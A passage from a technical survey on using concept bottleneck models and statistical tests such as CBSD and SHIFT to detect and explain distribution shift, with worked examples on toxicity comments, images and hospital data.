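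An object detector can provide yes-or-no concept labels. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives each image and a list of phrases to a detector, which draws a box around anything matching a phrase and reports its confidence. A concept counts as present if the confidence for at least one of its boxes exceeds a threshold. The method drops concepts that never get a box, which removes those no photograph can show, such as "loud music". The concept predictor then learns from these labels with the concept loss given above.

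These labels depend on the outcome, because Srivastava and colleagues gave the detector only the phrases listed for each image's class. If "yellow bill" is not on the list for a species, every photograph of that species gets the label "no", even if the bill is plainly yellow. This suits a model that predicts species, but an analyst who wants to know whether yellow bills have become more common should check every image for them.

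### Answers from a language model

Concept labels are harder to obtain for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) points out that the relevant properties of a text often depend on the task and context, so they are difficult to list and label in advance. The paper's toxicity classifier avoids this problem by learning its variables without labels, and the variables are named only after training.

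A language model makes it possible to define the concepts first. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) treats each concept as a yes/no question about the input, such as "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?" *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) presents a CBM for hate speech whose concepts are simple adjectives, which language models can assign accurately.

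Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked a large language model 674 questions about short passages from stories in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. Each question about a passage needs a separate call to the model, so applying the full list to 1,000 comments from each domain would take about 1.35 million calls. To reduce the number of calls, they trained a smaller model to answer all the questions at once. It gave the same answer as the large model 88.5 percent of the time on new stories. That figure could hide poor performance on rare concepts, because a model that almost always answers "no" will usually agree with the large model when most answers are "no".

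Language models can label subtle properties accurately. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model's labels for whether texts expressed ambition or envy matched human labels 92 percent of the time. But the comparison included only texts on which the human annotators largely agreed, so accuracy on ambiguous texts may be lower. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how uncertain the language model's labels are and accounts for this when training the concept predictor.

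The wording of a question can change what it measures. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari et al., 2026), an AI agent wrote questions about clinical notes to identify brain injuries in children. One of the first questions was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. The answer depended on how the clinician wrote the note, not just on the child's condition. The team told the agent to begin its questions with "Does the note mention the patient having", and the next model instead included a question about a normal score on the scale. If the original question were used to compare two hospitals, a difference in record-keeping could look like a difference in patients.

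A language model answers questions by reading the input itself, so its answers describe the data rather than what the embedding encodes. Suppose sarcasm has become more common in the comments but the classifier's embedding does not represent it. The language model's answers will show the increase, while a concept predictor that sees only the embedding can't detect it. The language model's answers are therefore better for learning how the comments have changed, but the concepts should come from the embedding when the aim is to explain why an MMD test on the embeddings rejected the null hypothesis.

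The question-answering models of Oda and colleagues combine the two approaches, because they take only the embedding as input but are trained on a language model's answers about the text. Training requires answers for 100 texts per question, or about 1.4 million answers for all 13,914 questions. After training, the models can be applied to the embeddings of new texts without further calls to the language model.

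### Scores, thresholds and calibration

The analyst can test either the scores or the labels. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes Boolean CBMs, which apply a threshold of 0.5, from fuzzy CBMs, which keep the continuous score. Most models in the survey by Knab and colleagues keep the continuous score. Scores preserve differences that labels discard, but they are more prone to leakage. A KS test gives the same result for logits and probabilities, because $\sigma$ preserves the order of the values, but a comparison of averages may not.

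A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the concept occurs among inputs with that score, so that 70 percent of the inputs with a score of 0.7 have the concept. The average of calibrated scores estimates how common the concept is, but the share of positive labels may be inaccurate. Suppose every source comment has a calibrated score of 0.3 for politics and every target comment has a calibrated score of 0.4. Then about 30 percent of the source comments and 40 percent of the target comments are political, but a threshold of 0.5 gives no positive labels in either domain.

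A common measure of miscalibration groups inputs with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the actual frequency of the concept in that group. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found an average gap of 2.4 percentage points for a standard CBM on the bird photographs and 5.0 points on CIFAR-10. These figures come from test images similar to the training images, and a predictor calibrated in the source may not be calibrated in the target.

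The best threshold depends on how the labels will be used. Oda and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.3 worked best for comparing, grouping and retrieving texts. At 0.3, the insult to the senator would count as angry, changing its labels from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1). A threshold that works well for retrieval may give the wrong frequency for a concept. To estimate frequencies, the analyst can use labeled source data to find the threshold that gives equal numbers of false positives and missed cases.

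The threshold has to be the same in both domains. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) labels chest x-rays by clustering their similarity scores into a high group and a low group. The algorithm always finds two groups, even if every image has the concept or none does. If the analyst clustered each domain separately, a shift that raised all the target domain's scores equally would raise the threshold by the same amount, and the labels would show no change. Standardizing each domain by its own mean would also hide the shift.

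A low score can also reflect evidence that a concept is absent, weak evidence that it is present, or a lack of information, and Knab and colleagues note that most CBMs do not distinguish between these cases. For example, if a bird's bill is outside the frame, the score for "yellow bill" may be low whatever the bill's color. If more of the target photographs are cropped this way, the test may indicate fewer yellow bills when only the framing has changed. A separate concept for "bill is visible" would help the analyst recognize this.

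### Concepts that occur together

A standard CBM treats concepts as independent given the input, so it estimates the probability that two concepts are both present by multiplying their scores. This can be wrong when the input leaves both uncertain. Park gives the example of faces on which it is unclear whether the person is wearing earrings or a necklace. If half of these people wear earrings, and a necklace is worn by three quarters of those with earrings and one quarter of those without, then half of them wear a necklace overall. Multiplying gives a 25 percent chance that a person wears both, but the correct figure is 37.5 percent.

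Researchers have proposed several ways to represent these dependencies. Autoregressive CBMs predict the concepts in a fixed order, using each one to help predict the next. Stochastic CBMs give the concept logits a joint normal distribution, so errors in different logits can be correlated. Park's model estimates the probability that an image belongs to each of several hidden classes, such as "dressed up", and treats the concepts as independent within each class. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) arranges the concepts in a graph based on a language model's reasoning, with a separate predictor at each node.

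Modeling the dependence between concepts matters most for predicting combinations of them. On the bird photographs, Park's model raised the accuracy of individual concepts only from 95.2 to 96.1 percent, but the negative log-likelihood of all the labels together fell from 16.5 to 1.2, so the model assigned much higher probability to the combinations that occurred. An analyst who tests one concept at a time would gain little from this. It could help more when a subgroup is defined by two concepts, such as comments that mention both a politician and a religion.

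*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a small module to an already trained CBM to estimate how the concepts vary together, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But a module trained on the source learns which concepts occur together there. If earrings and necklaces no longer occur together in the target, the module may still predict that they do whenever the image is unclear, which would partly hide the change.

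## Testing whether concept frequencies have changed

An analyst can use a fixed concept predictor to test whether a named property has become more or less common. The predictor labels every input in both samples, and a test compares the share of positive labels for each concept. This comparison does not measure whether the change harms a classifier.

### One concept at a time

Suppose the predictor labels 100 of 500 source comments and 150 of 500 target comments as political. The *two-proportion z-test* divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error. If nothing has changed, both shares estimate the same frequency, so the test computes the standard error from the combined share, 250/1,000 = 0.25:

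$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times (1/500 + 1/500)}} \approx 3.65$$

The p-value is about 0.00026. If the analyst tests 112 concepts, as many as the bird photographs have, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/112 ≈ 0.00045, so the change is significant. With 768 tests, one for each coordinate of a typical embedding, the threshold is about 0.000065, and a change with the same p-value is not significant. This comparison holds the p-value fixed, but the same rise in political comments could produce a larger or smaller z-score in a raw coordinate, depending on how the embedding represents politics.

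A change in the predicted labels shows a change in political comments only if the predictor's fidelity is the same in both domains.

### Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection

Wijaya and colleagues built a complete procedure around such tests, which they call Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD). It works as follows:

1. Train a concept predictor on labeled source data.
2. Apply it to new source data and to the target data.
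3. Test each concept for a difference between the two samples, and report a shift if at least one concept has changed.
4. Rank the concepts by how strongly each has shifted.

A concept can have more than two values, such as square, ellipse or heart for "shape". One version of CBSD takes the most likely value for each image and compares the counts using a chi-squared test. For a yes-or-no concept, the chi-squared statistic is the square of the z-score above. The other version keeps the predicted probabilities and uses either KS tests with a Bonferroni correction or MMD.

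The ranking uses the *concept shift score*. If $t_i$ is the test statistic for concept $i$ and there are $k$ concepts, the score is that concept's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{CSS}_i = \frac{t_i}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k}$$

Wijaya and colleagues tested CBSD on two collections of synthetic images. The dSprites images show a white shape that varies in type, size, rotation and position. The 3dshapes images show an object in a room and vary in the object's shape, size and color, the colors of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. A program generated every image from these factors, so the correct concept labels were known, whereas real photographs don't come with a complete list of factors.

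The researchers changed the target sample by removing images of one class, changing the mix of values for a chosen concept, adding noise, or moving and distorting the images. Each change had three strengths and affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the target sample, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. They ran every combination 100 times at a significance level of 0.05.

They compared CBSD with tests on the outputs of an ordinary classifier, the method that had performed best for Rabanser and colleagues. They also tested two general ways of representing the images with fewer numbers: principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most, and sparse random projection, which combines pixels using random weights.

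The dSprites classifier was trained only to recognize shapes. When the researchers removed images of one shape, CBSD and the classifier-output tests detected the change, but the two general methods did not. When they changed the mix of sizes or positions, CBSD detected it, but tests on the classifier's predicted classes missed it at every sample size. Tests on its class probabilities detected only some of these changes, and only in large samples. A network can recognize shapes without retaining much information about size or position. For changes in position, the general methods did better than the classifier-output tests.

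CBSD also ranked the concepts correctly in these cases. "Shape" came first after a shape was removed, "scale" after the mix of sizes changed, and the two position concepts after the images were moved. But some of its other explanations were less accurate. Shearing the images mainly affected "rotation", since no concept on the list described shear. Noise affected every concept, even though it didn't change the shapes or their sizes.

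The experiments favored CBSD because many of the shifts altered the same factors that the concept predictor had learned from exact labels, so the list of concepts was sure to include what had changed. When the shifts were small, CBSD was only slightly better than the other methods.

Most concept predictions were perfect on held-out images, but accuracy was 87 to 88 percent for the two position concepts and only 52 percent for rotation. Guessing among the 40 possible rotations would give 2.5 percent. Some of the rotation errors may come from the images themselves, because a square looks almost the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. An otherwise perfect predictor that could not tell these rotations apart would be right about 58 percent of the time. An inaccurate concept can still reveal a shift if its predictions change, but the change is harder to interpret.

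### Ranking is not effect size

The concept shift score shows how a concept's test statistic compares with the others, not how much the concept has changed. The following hypothetical chi-squared statistics for three yes-or-no concepts show the difference:

| Situation | Politics | Religion | Anger | Shift score for politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics rises from 20% to 30%, 500 comments per domain | 13.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
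| Same rise, 5,000 comments per domain | 133 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Same rise as in the first row, but religion also changes | 13.3 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| No significant change in any concept | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The rise in political comments is the same in the first three rows, yet the score ranges from 0.24 to 0.98. In the last row, the score is high although there is no evidence of change.

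The scores are also biased towards concepts with more values. When nothing has changed, the expected chi-squared statistic is one less than the number of values. In dSprites, "shape" has 3 values, "scale" has 6, "rotation" has 40 and each position concept has 32, so the expected statistics are 2, 5, 39, 31 and 31. These would give "rotation" a score of about 0.36 and "shape" a score of about 0.02. Comparing p-values would remove this bias, but a p-value does not measure the size of a change either.

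For yes-or-no labels, the difference in frequency is a simple measure of the size of the change. In the worked example it is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.7 to 15.3. For continuous scores, the analyst can measure how far apart the two distributions are. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for photographs and sketches in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. Scores for "red color" differed more than scores for "round shape", as expected, since many sketches have no color.

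*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares Reddit posts about chatbots from before and after the release of new AI models. A language model labeled the posts from their text, using a list of 236 concepts, so the labels did not come from an embedding. For each concept, the paper tests whether the difference in frequency is significant, using a two-proportion z-test or, when the counts are small, an exact test. It also reports the size of the difference with a 95 percent confidence interval.

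They also used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes instead of the chance of any false alarm. It is less strict than Bonferroni when many concepts have changed. With 768 tests, the p-value of 0.00026 would be significant if at least five of the p-values were that small or smaller.

Of the 60 changes highlighted across six releases, 58 were significant. After the release of GPT-4o, "Expectation Gap" rose by 19.4 points, with an interval from 17.7 to 21.0, as users complained that they could not yet use features shown in the launch demonstration. Significance depended on the number of posts as well as the size of the change. "Trust & Reliability" rose by 8.8 points after the release of DeepSeek R1, but this was not significant because there were only 119 posts from before the release. "Pricing & Limits" rose by only 3.1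 points after the release of Claude 4, which was significant with 1,058 posts before and 3,128 after.

These tests treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and discussions come in bursts, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. If each author in the worked example had written five comments, all on the same subject, the 500 comments per domain would carry only as much information as 100 independent comments. The z-score would fall from 3.65 to 1.63, and the p-value would rise to about 0.10.

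The labeling method may also explain some of the measured changes. To save computation, the researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and scored each post only for the concepts that the language model had proposed for its batch. Some concepts went from zero before a release to several percent after it. If the posts were batched by date, part of such a rise could come from scoring posts for the concept only after the release.

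*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* proposes keeping a bank of concepts and automatically flagging any that shift in a stream of new data. Repeating the tests as data arrive increases the chance of a false alarm, so continuous monitoring needs methods designed for repeated testing, such as the betting approach of Zhou and colleagues.

### Concepts that change together

Concepts often overlap or occur together, so a single change can affect several tests. In the Reddit study, "Pricing & Limits" fell from 12.2 to 6.1 percent of posts, while "Inconsistent Behavior Frustration" rose by 6.1 percentage points and "Expectation Gap" by 4.3. Anthropic had announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1 and introduced them about three weeks after the release. After reading a sample of the posts, Rahimzadeh and colleagues concluded that the three concepts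 partly reflected the same complaint. Users had first objected to the policy and later described how it interrupted their work. Someone who saw only the frequencies might have thought that users had stopped worrying about limits.

A *marginal test* examines one concept and ignores the others. Suppose the predictor also labels the 1,000 comments in the worked example for anger:

| Comments labeled angry | Source | Target |
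|---|---|---|
| Political comments | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Other comments | 40 of 400 (10%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| All comments | 120 of 500 (24%) | 155 of 500 (31%) |

A marginal test finds a rise in anger, with a p-value of about 0.013. But neither political comments nor other comments are angrier than before. Anger has risen only because political comments, which are usually angry, have become more common.

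A *conditional test* compares inputs that have the same values for the other concepts. Write $c_j$ for the concept under test, $c_{-j}$ for all the other concepts, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ for probabilities in the source and the target. The null hypothesis is

$$P_0(c_j = 1 \mid c_{-j}) = P_1(c_j = 1 \mid c_{-j})$$

for every combination of the other concepts. In the example, the conditional test of anger finds no difference at all. The conditional test of politics does find one: the share of political comments rises from 67 to 77 percent among angry comments and from 5 to 9 percent among the rest. A test that combines the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.007. The analyst can report that politics has become more common even among equally angry comments, while anger has not become more common among equally political ones. This doesn't prove that politics caused the change, because a property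 missing from the list could lie behind it.

Conditional tests can also detect changes that marginal tests miss. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) simulated a network of 25 sensors in which an attacker replaces one sensor's readings with a shuffled copy. Shuffling preserves the distribution of that sensor's readings but breaks their relationship with the other sensors' readings. When the sensors were most strongly related, the best conditional test identified the right sensor 96 percent of the time. Marginal KS tests, which the attack was designed to evade, almost never did. When the sensors were only weakly related, the same conditional test succeeded 13 percent of the time.

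### What a conditional test requires

In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) used marginal and conditional tests to find which concepts a model's predictions depend on. In their example, a classifier's score for "dog" is related to "stick" because dogs often appear with sticks, but the relationship disappears after conditioning on "tail" and "paws". The same reasoning applies to shifts if we replace the model's prediction with the domain.

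They also trained a network to count colored digits in images where they controlled how the digits occurred together. The number of red threes was related to the number of blue zeros only through the number of green fives. With a Gaussian kernel, the conditional test correctly treated the blue zeros as irrelevant once it accounted for the other digits, but with only 100 images, it ranked an irrelevant digit above the green fives. With a linear kernel, the test almost never detected anything.

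*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that if a test conditions on a continuous variable, such as a concept score, and its false-alarm rate never exceeds 5 percent for any distributions, its power cannot exceed 5 percent against any change. No two comments have exactly the same score, so the analyst has to assume that comments with similar scores are comparable.

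Yes-or-no labels avoid this problem because many inputs share the same label. But 20 other concepts can form more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no comments, so the analyst still needs a simplifying assumption. One option is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the domain from all the concept labels at once, then test each concept's coefficient.

The analyst can also reweight one sample to match the other, a method Lee and colleagues develop in general form. In the example, each political comment in the source gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each other source comment gets 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The weighted share of angry comments in the source is then 31 percent, the same as in the target. Reweighting works only if the analyst can estimate the weights well, which gets harder with more concepts.

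Including near-duplicate concepts makes a conditional test less useful. If "mentions politics" and "mentions a politician" almost always receive the same label, few comments have one without the other. Marginal tests may then show a clear rise in both concepts even though neither is significant in a conditional test. The analyst can merge such concepts beforehand or test them as a group.

Errors in the other concepts can cause false alarms too. Suppose the predictor misses a fifth of the political comments in both domains but labels anger perfectly. The comments it labels non-political then include some angry political ones, and there are more of these in the target. Among comments labeled non-political, the share that are angry rises from 13.3 percent in the source to 15.5 percent in the target, even though anger is equally common in both domains among comments that are truly political and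 among those that are not. With 500 comments per domain, the difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.44). With 10,000, the p-value is about 0.0006.

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, analyze this problem for tests that condition on an embedding instead of the full text. For a test based on correlations, they show that the false association depends on how much the discarded information would help predict each of the two tested variables (in a shift test, the concept and the domain), and on how strongly those two contributions are correlated. A property missing from the conditioning set therefore causes harm only if it is related to both variables, in which case the chance of a false alarm can approach 100 percent as the sample grows. In their experiments with texts from a language model, every embedding they tried produced this bias.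 They propose a test that allows for a chosen amount of missing information, but users cannot determine the right amount from the data alone.

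## Testing for subgroups harmed by a shift

A small change in how often a concept occurs can do a lot of damage if it affects inputs that are hard for the classifier. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT to detect such harm in two stages. First, an *aggregate test* uses all variables together to check whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than the analyst will tolerate. If there is evidence of such a subgroup, *detailed tests* check whether a change in a few chosen variables could explain the loss.

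### Splitting a subgroup's loss of accuracy

The change in average error splits into a covariate part and an outcome part, and the same split works within any subgroup $A$:

$$E_1[\ell \mid A] - E_0[\ell \mid A] = \big(E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_0[Z_0 \mid A]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid A]$$

For example, suppose short comments make up a tenth of both domains. Among comments of any length, 20 percent are political in the source and 50 percent in the target. In the source, the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of short political comments, 10 percent of other short comments and 5 percent of longer comments. In the target, its error rate on short political comments is 32 percent, and the other two rates are the same.

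| Short comments | Average error |
|---|---|
| Source mix, source error rates | 14% |
| Target mix, source error rates | 20% |
| Target mix, target error rates | 21% |

The covariate shift adds 6 percentage points to the error on short comments, and the outcome shift adds 1 point. Average accuracy over all comments falls by only 0.7 points.

SHIFT has a separate aggregate test for each part, because one subgroup may suffer from the covariate shift and another from the outcome shift. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest share of each domain that matters to the analyst and $\tau$ the largest loss to ignore. The two null hypotheses state that, for every subgroup $A$ larger than $\varepsilon$ in both domains,

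$$E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_0[Z_0 \mid A] \le \tau \quad \text{(covariate)}, \qquad E_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid A] \le \tau \quad \text{(outcome)}$$

With a minimum size of 5 percent and a tolerance of 2 points, the short comments make the first hypothesis false. A rejection means at least one harmed subgroup exists. The test doesn't have to determine exactly which inputs belong to that subgroup, so it needs less data than a method that does. Singh and colleagues still recommend setting the minimum size so that a subgroup contains at least 100 inputs.

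### Choosing a subgroup and testing it

There are too many possible subgroups to test them all, so SHIFT divides the data from both domains into two parts, usually halves. It uses the first part to learn one promising subgroup and the second part to test only that subgroup. Using the same data for both steps would cause false alarms, because the search would favor subgroups that look harmed only by chance. However, splitting means the test can miss real harm if the search picks a poor candidate.

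On the first part, SHIFT fits models $\hat Z_0$ and $\hat Z_1$ that predict the classifier's error for each kind of input in the source and the target. For an outcome shift, the best candidate follows directly from these models. It contains every input whose predicted error has risen by more than the tolerance:

$$\hat Z_1(x) - \hat Z_0(x) > \tau$$

A covariate shift is harder to search for, because it changes how common an input is but not the error rate on that input. SHIFT fits another model for the density ratio $\pi(x) = p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. The best candidate then has the form

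$$\big(\hat Z_0(x) - \lambda\big)\big(\omega\,\hat\pi(x) - 1\big) \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ separates easy inputs from hard ones, and $\omega$ is the subgroup's share of the source divided by its share of the target. SHIFT tries a grid of values for both. The subgroup combines hard inputs that have become relatively more common with easy inputs that have become relatively rarer, because this combination gives the largest rise in average error.

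Such a search can find a harmed subgroup even when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose half of the comments in each domain are sarcastic, and the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. From source to target, the share of comments that mention a date rises from 20 to 40 percent among both sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments, but dates have no effect on the classifier's errors. The search could then pick out the subgroup made up of sarcastic comments with a date and non-sarcastic comments without one. Sarcastic comments make up 20 percent of this subgroup in the source and 40 percent in the target, so its error rate rises from 14 to 18 percent. The classifier's overall error rate stays at 20 percent because sarcasm is equally common in both domains.

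Singh and colleagues recognized this problem, an example of *collider bias*. They drop variables that are uncorrelated with the classifier's error before running the covariate tests, which would remove the dates here. This works better for named variables than for embeddings, because a single embedding coordinate may reflect both sarcasm and dates. Such a coordinate can pass the filter because of the sarcasm, which keeps the dates in the tests.

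### Correcting the estimate

To test the candidate subgroup for a covariate shift, SHIFT has to estimate $E_1[Z_0 \mid A]$, because it can't observe this quantity directly. It is the average error the classifier would make on the subgroup's target inputs if its error rate on each input were the same as in the source. A simple *plug-in estimate* averages the model's predictions $\hat Z_0(x)$ over those inputs, but any systematic mistake in the predictions carries over into the estimate.

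SHIFT corrects the estimate with the errors that the classifier actually made in the source. Let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the numbers of source and target inputs in the subgroup, and let $\hat\pi_A$ be the estimated density ratio within it. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{target}} \hat Z_0(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{source}} \hat\pi_A(x)\,\big(\ell - \hat Z_0(x)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the model's predictions were from the actual errors on source inputs, giving more weight to inputs that are common in the target.

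In the example, suppose the model predicts an error of 25 percent on short political comments instead of the true 30 percent. The plug-in estimate is then 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5 percent, which is 2.5 points too low. Political comments make up 20 percent of the short source comments, and their correct weight is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The correction adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, raising the estimate to the correct 20 percent. If SHIFT instead estimated the weight as 2.25, the result would be 19.75 percent, a quarter of a point too low.

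The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in the two models, so neither model has to be very accurate. If this product shrinks fast enough as the sample grows, the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level. The guarantee also requires every kind of input in the target to occur in the source, since otherwise there are no source errors to learn from for the missing inputs. In a simulation with only a covariate shift, the outcome test wrongly rejected when it used plug-in estimates, while the corrected version controlled its false-alarm rate.

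### Power in simulations

Singh and colleagues compared the aggregate tests with MMD and with KCI, a kernel test of conditional independence. They simulated ten variables and 2,000 data points per domain. They used 20 percent of the data to learn the subgroup and the rest to test it. In the outcome experiment, the relation between the first variable and the outcome changed only in a subgroup that made up 7.8 percent of the data, and average accuracy fell by 0.5 points. In the covariate experiment, only the mean of the first variable changed. They set SHIFT's tolerance to zero because the kernel tests check for differences of any size.

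| Simulated shift | Power of SHIFT | Power of KCI | Power of MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Covariate shift | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

SHIFT had the highest power in both experiments, but the estimates are imprecise. Its 95 percent interval for the outcome shift runs from 0.42 to 0.70. The paper reports 25 simulated datasets, although a rate such as 0.26 would require 50.

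The comparison also favored a method that looks for harm in a subgroup, because the researchers simulated that kind of shift. Even so, SHIFT missed the outcome shift 44 percent of the time with only ten variables. The subgroups it learned matched the true ones with an accuracy of 73.7 percent for the outcome shift and 41.9 percent for the covariate shift, so the test can correctly reject the null hypothesis and still describe poorly who was harmed.

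### Testing possible explanations

After the aggregate test rejects, the analyst chooses a variable or a small set of variables $x_s$ as a possible explanation. For a covariate shift, SHIFT constructs a hypothetical domain in which these variables have their target distribution, while all the others, $x_{-s}$, keep the relation to them that they had in the source:

$$p_s(x) = p_1(x_s)\,p_0(x_{-s} \mid x_s)$$

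If this partial change would raise the error in every subgroup about as much as the full covariate shift did, the chosen variables are a good explanation. The null hypothesis states that, for every large enough subgroup,

$$E_1[Z_0 \mid A] - E_s[Z_0 \mid A] \le \tau$$

where $E_s$ is an average over the hypothetical domain.

For an outcome shift, the hypothetical domain keeps the target's inputs and changes how outcomes depend on them. The probability of each outcome may depend only on the chosen variables and on $\mu_0(x)$, the probability of a positive outcome for input $x$ in the source. If the only change is that target raters are stricter about political comments, the probability that they call a comment toxic should depend only on whether it is political and how likely source raters were to call it toxic. The null hypothesis is $E_1[Z_1 - Z_s \mid A] \le \tau$, where $Z_s$ is the classifier's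 expected error under this partial change.

Unlike in an aggregate test, rejecting the null hypothesis in a detailed test rules an explanation out, so SHIFT *flags* a set of variables as a possible explanation when the test's p-value is above 0.05. Even without a Bonferroni correction, a true explanation among the candidates has at most a 5 percent chance of being ruled out in large samples, however many others the analyst tests. A correction would make rejections rarer and leave more false explanations flagged.

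The inequality is also one-sided, so an explanation that predicts too much harm can pass. Suppose political comments become more common, but the new ones are easier for the model. If we raise the frequency of political comments in the source data, the predicted loss will be larger than the actual loss, but the test might not reject this explanation.

In simulations with 8,000 points per domain, the detailed tests identified the right variable. In one simulation, the means of two variables shifted, but the second had almost no influence on the outcome. SHIFT flagged only the first. KS tests correctly detected that both had shifted, but they do not measure the effect on accuracy.

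Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved the model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The covariate test found a subgroup of 41.8 percent of the target patients in which accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points. The number of emergency-department visits was the strongest candidate explanation for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the covariate test was no longer significant.

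In a second case, a model trained in Nebraska to predict public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. The detailed tests flagged demographic variables. Updating the model with these variables for only the affected subgroup raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it on all variables for everyone raised it to 0.730, though the confidence intervals for the two updated AUCs overlap.

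### The toxicity classifier

The readmission and insurance data consisted of named variables, but for the toxicity classifier, Singh and colleagues ran the aggregate tests on 768-dimensional embeddings. The p-value was 0.00 for a covariate shift and 0.83 for an outcome shift. This is evidence that a change in the mix of comments harmed at least one subgroup behind the 1.3-point average drop. Raters may still have applied different standards in the two domains, since the test for an outcome shift may have had little power.

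Both results are harder to interpret because every target comment mentions the female gender and no source comment does. If the embedding represents this property clearly, few source comments resemble the target comments, so the model of source errors has to extrapolate, and the split between covariate and outcome shift depends on that extrapolation. SHIFT keeps its estimated domain probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 so that no comment gets an enormous weight, but this doesn't make up for the lack of similar source comments.

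The researchers used GPT-4o to help them read comments from the detected subgroup and found that those in the target more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. Reading examples is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but it can miss small changes. *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes* (Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal, 2026) presents a method that explains the difference between two sets of notes by selecting representative notes from each. The method recovered obvious changes in yes-or-no properties well but subtler ones poorly.

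Singh and colleagues did not run the detailed tests on the comments, because the tests need variables that people can interpret. They suggest using a CBM to supply these variables. No published study appears to have tried this since, but SHIFT's formulas allow at least two designs.

### Using concepts throughout

In the first design, concept labels replace the embedding in both stages. The analyst applies a fixed concept predictor to every comment and gives SHIFT the resulting table of yes-or-no labels. $Z_0$ is then the classifier's error rate among source comments with a given combination of labels, and every subgroup is defined by a rule such as "short and political".

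With 20 concepts instead of 768 coordinates, the error and density models are easier to fit. The filter against collider bias also works as intended, because the analyst can drop a named concept that is unrelated to the classifier's errors. The analyst can also use other methods for named variables. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) attributes the loss of performance from an outcome shift to a small set of features. Its method was designed for tabular data, and a table of concept labels has the same form.

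The test's main weakness is that it can only find subgroups that the concepts can describe. In the running example, suppose the concept list includes politics but not length. Among all source comments, the classifier is wrong on 7.5 percent of the political ones and 5.5 percent of the rest. Changing the mix of these two kinds can raise a subgroup's error by at most 2 points. At a tolerance of 2 points, the covariate test will therefore miss the 6-point loss among short comments, however large the sample. A missing concept can also make a covariate shift look like an outcome shift.

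The analyst should leave out any concept that defines the domains. If "mentions the female gender" were on the list for the toxicity study, no combination of labels in the target would occur in the source, and the analyst could not use the data to tell the two kinds of shift apart. Long concept lists cause a milder version of this problem, because some combinations will be common in the target but absent from the source sample.

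### Using concepts only as explanations

The second design keeps the embedding for the aggregate test and uses the concepts only for the detailed tests. It can detect harm to short comments even if no listed concept describes length, as long as the embedding captures it. The analyst then checks whether a change in the frequency of a named concept could explain the harm.

A concept is not one of the embedding's coordinates, but the predictor computes its label from the embedding, so SHIFT's formula still applies. Write $c(x)$ for the label of a comment with embedding $x$. The hypothetical domain has the target's frequency of the concept, while comments with the same label have the same distribution of embeddings as in the source:

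$$p_s(x) = p_1(c(x))\,p_0(x \mid c(x)) = p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(c(x))}{p_0(c(x))}$$

The second step uses the fact that $p_0(x) = p_0(c(x))\,p_0(x \mid c(x))$. The analyst can therefore simulate the change by giving each source comment the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_1(c(x))}{p_0(c(x))}$$

which is the frequency of its label in the target divided by the frequency in the source. The expected error in a subgroup is the weighted average of the source errors:

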